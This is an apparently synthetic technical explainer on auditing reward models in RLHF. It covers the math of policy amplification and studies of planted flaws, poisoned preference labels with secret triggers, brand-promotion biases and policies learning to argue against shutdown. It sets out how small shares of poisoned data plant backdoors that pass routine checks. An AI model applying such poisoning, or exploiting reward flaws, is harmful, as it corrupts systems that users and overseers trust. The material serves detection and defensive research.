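# Detecting a reward model's planted flaws from the behavior of policies trained against it

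## Reward models, planted flaws and the two places to look for them

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Developers use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy. A copy from before this training, called the reference policy, is kept unchanged for comparison.

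Reward models stand in for human judgment where no program can check an answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) say that the current standard is rewards a program can verify, such as unit tests for code. They argue that reward models fitted to human preferences remain valuable for open-ended work like clinical counseling and creative writing, where quality is hard to verify and to specify in full. Scoring errors in such work are hard to spot for the same reason.

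Those errors can be systematic. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) lists length, formatting, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the attributes that earlier studies found reward models score too highly. A policy trained against such a model may drift toward the attribute. An auditor can therefore search the reward model for the error, or search the policy for its effects. With many released models, outsiders get only the policy, so it matters in practice whether the policy alone is enough.

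### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The training data consist of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two answers and marks one as better, $y^+$, and the other as worse, $y^-$. To turn such marks into scores, developers most often use a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability of preferring one answer to the gap between the two scores:

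$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative log of those probabilities over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

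$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is about 0.31 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which developers add a small linear layer to an existing language model to convert its internal representation of the last token into a single number.

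The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every possible answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preference probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift doesn't change the optimal policy either, even if its size varies from prompt to prompt. A flaw can therefore do damage only if it changes the scores of answers to the same prompt relative to one another.

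Comparison labels also record only which answer the annotator preferred, not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) center their analysis on this limitation in *Alignment Tampering*. If the better answers in a dataset share an incidental habit, the labels give no way to tell the habit from the quality. More data of the same kind may not help, because many reward functions fit the same set of comparisons. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this ambiguity does not depend on sample size.

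### Training a policy against the scores

Once the reward model exists, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ now stands for the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference policy. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The term that $\beta$ multiplies is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it equals the average, over answers that the policy produces, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$.

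For each answer, the policy receives the score minus $\beta$ times that log ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy does loses about 0.23 points. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

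Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. This means we can't tell how much a flaw's two-point bonus will affect the policy without knowing $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution that shows this dependence, and the account of amplification starts from it.

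Several methods optimize this objective, exactly or approximately. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Rafailov and colleagues call the standard approach, samples answers and raises the probability of those that score better than expected. A second network, the value model, predicts the expected score. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), this network is often as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek AI introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't need a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and an answer gains probability if it scores above the group's mean.

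Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the annotators' comparisons. Its implicit reward, which replaces the reward model's score, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability of an answer. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires no policy training, so researchers can use it as a low-compute preview of what optimizing against that reward model does.

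### Planted flaws

A planted flaw is a scoring error that a researcher puts into a reward model on purpose. An invented case will make the two main kinds concrete. Let Norvane be a fictional maker of kettles, and let $r$ be an ordinary reward model. A researcher adds a bonus $b$ to every answer that names the brand:

$$r_{\text{constant}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ names Norvane}\,]$$

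The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is a constant bias, which raises the score of responses with the attribute by $b$ on all prompts, or lowers it if $b$ is negative. Suppose a user asks which kettle to buy. A careful answer that explains what to look for scores 3, and a thinner answer that recommends Norvane scores 2, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the careful answer wins 73% of the time. With $b = 2$, the thinner answer scores 4 and wins 73% of the time instead.

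Now let the bonus apply only when the prompt contains the phrase "this weekend":

$$r_{\text{triggered}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,x \text{ contains "this weekend"}\,]\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ names Norvane}\,]$$

This is a triggered flaw, also called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. On every other prompt the scores are exactly those of $r$, so an auditor who never uses the phrase will see no sign of the flaw. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) defines its triggered flaw as a reversal in which the answer that annotators chose outscores the one they rejected on a clean prompt, but scores lower when the prompt contains the trigger.

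The choice of trigger affects how easily ordinary testing will find it. Rando and Tramèr mostly used a secret word that normal users would have no reason to type. Hahm and colleagues, who built their trigger into a language model rather than a reward model, chose "can you" because it occurs naturally in their dataset's prompts. Any large test set will contain thousands of ordinary phrases like "can you" or "this weekend", so the auditor probably already has the relevant prompts and only lacks a reason to group them. If the trigger is a nonsense string, the auditor has to get it from somewhere other than the test set.

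Researchers plant flaws in a reward model so that they can tell what an audit missed. An audit that finds five natural flaws may have found all of them or one in ten, and there is no list to check it against. If a researcher plants twenty flaws and the audit finds fourteen, the researcher can examine the six it missed and look for what they have in common. Wang and colleagues planted constant biases for this purpose. They added a scalar to the score whenever a text-matching rule detected an attribute, such as an opening "Sure" or "Certainly", and then measured how often their search proposed the right attribute.

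A planted flaw is an imperfect answer key. A reward model with a planted flaw usually has natural ones too, so a finding that does not match the planted rule could be a false alarm or a real flaw. Grading a near miss also takes judgment. Wang and colleagues warn that the description their search returns may be a special case of a broader bias, or an attribute that only correlates with the true one. And the researcher knows the exact answer only after editing the score itself. Rando and Tramèr instead altered some of the annotators' comparisons, so what the reward model learned from them is unknown until someone measures it.

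Planted flaws also tend to be clear-cut. A flaw triggered by something a few lines of code can detect, such as the mention of a brand, makes a convenient test, but catching it is weak evidence that the same audit would catch a preference for a confident tone.

### The reward model and the policy

A reward-model audit examines the reward model's scores or internals directly. Its basic tool is the counterfactual pair, two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. Wang and colleagues define the strength of a bias as the average score difference across such pairs. They call the attribute a bias if that difference is positive but an independent judge, in their case another language model, rates the answers with the attribute as worse. For Norvane, the auditor would take an answer about kettles, write a version that names the brand and is otherwise the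 same, and compare the two scores. If the pairs are well matched, the average difference is roughly $b$ plus any difference the mention already made to the unaltered reward model's scores.

A policy-level test examines only models trained against the reward model. The auditor asks the policy about kettles and counts how often its answers mention Norvane. With access to the weights, the auditor can instead compute the probability the policy assigns to an answer that mentions Norvane.

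The two searches cover different answers. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers used to check a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, the answers that the trained policy produces. If no answer in the audit set names Norvane, and the auditor doesn't think to write one, the bonus won't show up in the scores on that set. Meanwhile, the policy may have started producing the kind of answers that the audit set lacks.

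Wang and colleagues argue that finding a bias in the reward model, before anyone has trained a policy, lets developers fix it earlier. They concede that such a bias may never reach the policy, since answers with the attribute it favors can be very different from anything the reference policy writes. But they think it is still worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which biases will surface during optimization.

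A developer who owns both models can do both searches, but an outsider often cannot. Some reward models are public. Wang and colleagues searched one with open weights, and Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned reward models together with the policies trained on them. Commercial reward models are mostly not public, and Lambert observes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Baldo and colleagues used a proprietary reward model for clinical counseling, which its developers fitted to preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. If a company released a counseling assistant trained on such a model, outsiders could question the assistant but could not score its replies with the reward model, so they could test only the policy.

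Even insiders face a variant of this situation with DPO. DPO never builds a separate reward model, so an auditor has only the comparison data, the policy, and the implicit reward computed from the policy and the reference policy.

### Noticing, naming and tracing

"Detecting a flaw" can mean three quite different achievements, and an audit that manages one of them may fail at the next.

Noticing, the least demanding kind of detection, means establishing that something is wrong with the policy, without necessarily being able to say what. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy is exploiting the reward model if its reward model score keeps rising during training while its score on an external benchmark falls. This gives a developer reason to stop and investigate, but it doesn't identify the flaw. This check also requires the reward model's scores, so an outsider would need another sign,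 perhaps a surprising number of conversations that end in the same recommendation.

Naming the scoring rule means stating which attribute the reward model misscores, in which direction and under what conditions. Suppose the policy recommends Norvane unusually often. The rule might be a bonus for Norvane, but if the reference policy already favored Norvane, it could also be a bonus for naming any brand or for giving one definite recommendation instead of a list. These rules would lead to different behavior on questions about, say, running shoes, so the auditor has to ask such questions to tell them apart. For the triggered version, a full answer must also include the phrase "this weekend", because reporting only that the policy sometimes promotes a brand leaves out the condition.

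Tracing a policy's habit means showing that the reward model is its source. A policy can promote Norvane because the reference policy already did, because somebody put an instruction in its prompt, or because it learned the habit in an earlier stage of training. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, sometimes with several specialized models merged at the end, so a habit could have many other sources. Even if the reward model is flawed, the flaw may have come from elsewhere. In the scenario that Hahm and colleagues study, the language model under training writes the answers that annotators compare. Its better answers happen to include the brand name, and the annotators choose them for their quality. To trace the habit, Hahm and colleagues counted how often it appeared in chosen and rejected answers, then had the reward model score pairs of answers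 with similar content, only one of which showed the habit.

Both of those steps need material that an outsider lacks. Researchers who plant a flaw can test its effect more directly by training a comparison policy in the same way against a reward model without the planted flaw. If only the policy trained on the bonus recommends Norvane, and the difference holds up over repeated training runs, the bonus is responsible. Nobody outside the company can run that experiment on a released model whose reward model is secret.

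The difficulty of these tasks depends on where the auditor starts. An auditor who scores counterfactual pairs and finds two extra points for Norvane learns both the rule and its location, but not whether any policy will recommend the kettle. Starting from the policy, the auditor can see the recommendations but has to infer the rule from them, then trace it to a reward model that may be inaccessible.

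## How reinforcement learning amplifies a planted scoring rule

Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model gives two extra points to responses that name the brand Norvane. Under some assumptions, the auditor can calculate how often a policy trained on those scores will name the brand, because the training objective has an exact solution that depends on the bonus in a simple way. The auditor can also calculate the size of the bonus from how often the policy names the brand. Real training runs often break the assumptions, and then the estimate can be off by a factor of several hundred.

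### The policy that training aims for

The penalized objective treats each prompt separately, so we can fix one prompt $x$ and look for the best distribution over answers to it. The score and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's answers. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, they merge into a single logarithm for each answer:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

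The denominator on the right is the reference policy's probability times a factor that grows with the score. These products don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective, averaged over the policy's answers and written in terms of $\pi^*$, equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof.

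Physicists call $\pi^*$ a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov independently derived related results in control theory in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered them.

The optimal policy only reweights answers that the reference policy could already give. With $\beta = 1$, a reward one point higher than another answer's multiplies the relative odds by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

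### From a bonus to a habit

Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of the reference policy's answers to a prompt that show some attribute, and let a researcher add a bonus $b$ to the score of every such answer. To get the optimal policy's rate $p^*$, add up $\pi^*$ over the answers with the attribute and over the answers without it, then divide one total by the other:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot e^{b/\beta}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

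Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers that have the attribute, and $m_0$ is the same average over those that lack it, where $r$ is the unaltered reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compare the same two averages in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to establish when training raises the rate of any yes-or-no attribute.

If the attribute is independent of everything else the reward model scores, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are equal. Taking logarithms then gives

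$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

A constant bonus $b$ adds $b/\beta$ to the log-odds of the attribute. If $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. An attribute with a base rate of 1% goes from odds of 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1, a rate of 60%. With a base rate of one in a million, the same factor raises the rate to only 0.015%, or one answer in about 6,700. An auditor who read a thousand answers would certainly notice the first attribute but probably never see the second.

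The rates below all follow from a half-point bonus:

| Base rate | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 97% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 60% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.00016% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

If a reward model adds half a point for an attribute, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a response with the attribute would win 62% of otherwise even comparisons. An auditor might dismiss that preference as a matter of taste. Reinforcement learning amplifies it until the attribute appears in most of the policy's answers.

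An even smaller bonus can still change a policy's behavior substantially. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which stressful working conditions bias some annotators' judgments. If a fifth of the labels come from such conditions, and each of those labels is 15 percentage points more likely to favor a certain kind of answer, then that answer's win rate in an otherwise even comparison rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives that kind of answer an extra 0.12 points. Training a policy against it with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of such an answer by 3.3, which raises its frequency from 20% to 45%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the size of this bias in real preference data.

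### When the assumptions fail

The simple formula assumes that the attribute is unrelated to the rest of the reward, which is rarely true. When the two are related, $\beta$ can affect even the direction of the change. For example, if all answers without the attribute score 0, while 99% of answers with it score −1 and the other 1% score +1, answers with the attribute score almost a full point lower on average. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is 0.39, and the attribute becomes rarer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 220 because the rare high-scoring answers dominate $m_1$, and a 1% base rate becomes 69%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. When optimization is weak, the gap between the average scores determines the direction, and as $\beta$ falls, the highest-scoring answers count for more. An auditor who reports only an average gap may therefore predict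 the wrong direction.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the optimum when run near convergence with a sufficiently flexible model. A small $\beta$ makes the optimum harder to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers pass-or-fail rewards, argues that a language model can easily learn to put nearly all its probability on one acceptable answer, while the optimum spreads probability over all acceptable answers in the reference policy's proportions. With a small $\beta$, the policy therefore tends to collapse onto a few answers during training. How often an attribute appears would then depend on whether those few answers happen to contain it.

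*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO settles on do not have the exponential form. As a policy concentrates on fewer answers, the spread of its scores shrinks, and the KL penalty counts for less relative to the reward. The base rate still matters under GRPO. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a rule for how the success rate changes from one round of GRPO to the next, and that rule depends on the reference policy's success rate. The log-odds formula is therefore a rough guide to a GRPO-trained policy.

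### From a habit back to the bonus

Solving the simple formula for the bonus gives an estimate that needs only the two rates and $\beta$:

$$\hat b = \beta\left[\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

An auditor who sees an attribute go from 1% to 60% of answers under $\beta = 0.1$ recovers the half point. With 500 answers from each policy, the estimate is 0.5 ± 0.09. Nearly all of that uncertainty arises because only about five answers show the attribute before training. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can estimate only the ratio $b/\beta$.

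Pooling different kinds of prompts causes a larger error in the estimated bonus. Suppose the reference policy names Norvane in 10% of its answers about kettles and in no other answers, and a tenth of all prompts are about kettles, so the overall base rate is 1%. With the half-point bonus, the optimal policy names the brand in 94% of its answers about kettles, which raises the overall rate to 9.4%. Putting the two overall rates into the formula gives a bonus of 0.23, less than half the true value. The auditor has to compute the shift for kettle prompts alone.

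If the attribute correlates with the rest of the reward, the estimate returns $b + \beta\log(m_1/m_0)$. This effective bonus combines the planted points with the reward for features that usually accompany the attribute. Shapira and colleagues found that the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making a policy more sycophantic on a given prompt is a penalty on agreement equal to the second term, $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, when that term is positive.

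If a comparison policy has the same $\beta$ and reference policy as the flawed policy, its odds contain the same factor $m_1/m_0$. Dividing the flawed policy's odds by the comparison policy's odds cancels that factor and leaves $e^{b/\beta}$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this cancellation for the odds between two individual answers. The result no longer requires independence, but it still requires both runs to have reached the optimum.

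### The ceiling on best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling can only keep an answer with the attribute if at least one of the N draws has it. The rate after selection therefore cannot exceed

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $N = 16$, the ceiling is about 97% for a base rate of $p = 0.2$, 15% for a base rate of 1%, and 16 in a million for a base rate of one in a million. Selection reaches the ceiling only if every answer with the attribute outscores every answer without it. If the attribute has nothing to do with the score, the rate stays at $p$.

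Only the ranking of answers determines where the rate falls between these limits. Shapira and colleagues show that, when ties are negligible, best-of-$N$ selection multiplies an answer's probability by $N\,U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. For $N = 16$, the best answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Doubling every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a bonus matters only through the number of places it moves an answer up. If the rest of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a half-point bonus for an attribute found in 1% of answers raises that share to only about 2% under best-of-16.

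Best-of-16 sampling shows a weaker version of the effect of training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ from the reference policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for $N = 16$. Taking any attribute from 1% to 60% requires a divergence of at least 2.1, so best-of-16 cannot produce a shift that large. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-$N$ wins almost as many comparisons against the reference policy as any policy at the same divergence could.

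An auditor who wants to preview a particular $\beta$ can use soft best-of-n. This method draws one candidate at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the candidate's score, instead of always keeping the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result's divergence from the exponential optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of candidates.

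### A flaw that entered through honest labels

Hahm and colleagues traced a scoring error that favored the word "AI" from the comparison data through the reward model to the policy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on good and bad answers that they had other models write. The good answers used "AI" in nearly every sentence, while the bad ones left it out and told users to do harmful things. The fine-tuned model used the word in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger phrase "can you" and in 11.8% of those to other prompts.

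This model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a comparison pair. Only the best answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the worst answer did in 0.12%.

Accurate judgments of quality were enough to make the word "AI" more common in preferred answers, even though nobody had altered a label. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. Human annotators' preferences showed the same imbalance. In a survey covering 993 prompts, the word appeared only in the best answer in 36.05% of cases and only in the worst in 1.31%.

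Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons and tested it on 1,000 matched pairs of answers, with and without the word "AI". The answer with "AI" scored higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. This 0.61-point gap is small for such lopsided data. If the keyword had been the only difference the reward model could detect, fitting 41.21% against 0.12% would have required a gap of about 5.8 points. The reward model must have fitted most of the preferences using quality, as it should, and only the remainder using the keyword.

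On 500 test prompts, the starting model used the keyword "AI" in 19.4% of its answers. After training with either PPO or DPO, that share rose to 100%. DPO's implicit reward favored the keyword in 74.4% of matched pairs. Only about a fifth of the prompts in HH-RLHF contain the trigger "can you", so the trained policies were using the keyword with or without the trigger.

Best-of-16 sampling took the share from 0.20 to 0.60. Hahm and colleagues repeated that experiment with other starting models, and the ceiling puts the results in proportion:

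| Starting model | Base rate | Rate under best-of-16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with trigger | 20% | 60% | 97% |
| Built on LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 78.2% | 98.9% |
| No trigger, "AI" tied to quality on all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% | 99.99% |
| "AI" only weakly tied to quality | 11.0% | 33.2% | 84.5% |

The ceilings are slightly too high because they assume the same base rate on every prompt. For the original model, using 42.4% for the fifth of prompts with the trigger and 11.8% for the rest lowers the ceiling from 97% to about 89%. In another version, Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without "AI" equally good, and the keyword did not spread. Nine other habits, including promoting Tesla and arguing against being switched off, became more common under best-of-N when they were tied to quality.

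### Clean starting models and diluted data

In these experiments, the keyword was already correlated with quality in the policy's own responses, so they don't show what the reward model's bias can do alone. To test this, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two other models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 10,000 ordinary conversations. They checked that the keyword was not correlated with higher quality in these clean models by using an outside reward model, and found that raising N from 4 to 16 slightly lowered the keyword's rate in both. Then they trained reward models on the flawed comparison data and ran PPO against them.

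The keyword spread, but far less. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, it had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% of answers in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen rise is well beyond chance. If each rate comes from 500 answers, as in the main experiment, the Llama rise has a margin of error of about four points, roughly the size of the rise itself, so chance could almost explain it. Comparison policies trained with PPO on data without the keyword pattern would have shown how much of each rise the flaw caused.

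Hahm and colleagues also tested how much flawed data the effect requires. They mixed pairs in which only the chosen answer contained "AI" into the unmodified HH-RLHF comparisons, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. They then trained reward models on the mixtures and used them for best-of-N sampling. At 5%, the keyword spread about as much as with the original dataset, in which 41% of pairs had that form. Ordinary comparisons probably seldom depend on whether an answer mentions "AI", so the other 95% of the data would do little to contradict the pattern. Someone reading a sample of the comparisons could easily overlook flawed pairs at that rate.

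### Why similar reward biases gave such different policies

The main experiment and the clean-model experiment used the same flawed comparisons, but one policy reached 100% and another 15%. The difference in base rates explains little of this gap, since 19.4% and 10% are only 0.8 apart in log-odds.

The largest known difference is that the original starting model's answers that mentioned "AI" also tended to be better. On matched pairs, the reward model added 0.61 points for "AI". On the answers the starting model wrote, those with "AI" averaged 6.57 and those without averaged −1.91, a gap of 8.48. More than nine-tenths of that gap came from quality, so PPO could spread the keyword just by making the model write more of its good answers. This could not happen with the clean models, because their good answers were no more likely to mention "AI". The keyword also did not spread in the version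 with equal quality, which supports this explanation. So does the finding that it spread under best-of-N even with outside reward models that scored it lower on matched pairs.

The formula predicts full amplification for the clean models too, so quality cannot be the whole explanation. Hahm and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for PPO. At that strength, a 0.61-point bonus adds 610 to the log-odds, which would push any realistic base rate to 100%. The clean policies must have stopped far short of the optimum, unless their reward models had almost no keyword bias. The 0.61-point gap comes from the original reward model, and the gaps for the clean models may differ. The reported rates also come from the checkpoint with the highest win rate, so they describe a point partway through training. Early in training, a keyword bonus of half a point competes with everything else that makes one answer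 outscore another.

An auditor who ignored this and applied the inverted formula to the rise from 10.0% to 21.4% would estimate a bonus of 0.0009 points, nearly 700 times smaller than 0.61. The saturated policy's rate rounds to 1.00, so it could be anything above 99.5%, and the formula gives only a lower bound of 0.007 points on the effective bonus. An auditor could correctly conclude from either policy that training favored the keyword, but could not usefully estimate by how much.

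### Other measurements

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's bias at least predicts the direction of the policy's change. They used factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. A model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then ran best-of-N with a different language model. Sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the bias predicts the direction, since it was measured on answers from a different model than the one used for best-of-N. The evidence for full training is weaker. A model already trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its predecessor over the whole set of prompts.

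Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO with $\beta = 0.02$ and added a rule that subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens of length. Across four random seeds, the policy's answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident in tone, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The rule did not score confidence, so an auditor who saw only the overconfident policy would have had to guess that a length penalty was the cause.

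OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's commercial models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

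OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The formula doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and implies no change on unrewarded prompts. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so behavior learned under one condition can appear under another. OpenAI suspects that reusing model outputs as training examples spread the words further, and it found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

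## Why some planted flaws never reach the policy

The keyword that Hahm and colleagues studied spread to every answer of one policy but barely spread in another. In other cases, researchers have measured a flaw in a reward model, trained a policy against that model, and found no visible change in the policy's answers. An auditor who saw only that policy would wrongly conclude that its reward model was sound.

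### A flaw that appeared in the reward model first

Rando and Tramèr ran the main early experiment on this gap in 2023. They used about 42,500 public comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a fixed share of these, they added a secret trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so the more harmful answer was marked as better. They trained reward models on this data, then used PPO to train policies against them, starting from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open language model.

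With no poisoned labels, the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the labels, or 212 comparisons, cut that to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was still 74.5%, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the flaw.

The policy needed ten times as many poisoned labels. To test the policies, Rando and Tramèr generated answers to 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score how harmful the answers were. Policies of both sizes gave harmful answers to prompts with the trigger only when at least 5% of the labels were poisoned.

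| Poisoned labels | Reward model accuracy without trigger | Reward model accuracy with trigger | Policy harmful with trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Part of this gap comes from how the reward model and the policy were measured. A reward model that is right 73% of the time would be right 27% of the time if its preferences were perfectly reversed. At a 5% poisoning rate the reversal is almost complete, but at 0.5% the reward model still ranks more than two-fifths of the triggered pairs correctly, which gives the policy only a weak and inconsistent incentive. The policy test was also fairly insensitive, because Rando and Tramèr generated each answer by always taking the most probable next token. A harmful answer could have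 become much more likely at 3% or 4% without appearing in the test.

Rando and Tramèr attribute the rest of the gap mainly to the poisoner's lack of control over what the policy writes, since the policy has to produce harmful answers before the reward model can reward them. Poisoning a larger share of the data helps the attack by making the reward model more confident in its reversed preferences and by putting more triggered prompts into PPO training. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates poisoned labels because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among annotators. This explains the gap less well, since noisy labels enter through the reward model, which had already learned the flaw at 0.5% poisoning.

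The 5% threshold depends on the training setup. With 3% of the labels poisoned, a second pass of PPO over the prompts was enough to make the policy harmful, though less harmful than after one pass at 5%. Restricting the poisoned labels to a single topic was also enough at 3%, but the resulting policy seldom misbehaved on other topics.

### Strong preferences with weak effects

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured both stages for flaws that had no trigger. Its reward models favored answers that mentioned a particular entity, such as Coca-Cola or Shell, in a positive or negative light. Six entities, two sentiments and two datasets gave 24 cases. The poisoned comparisons made up 1% of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit, and 4.6% of HH-RLHF.

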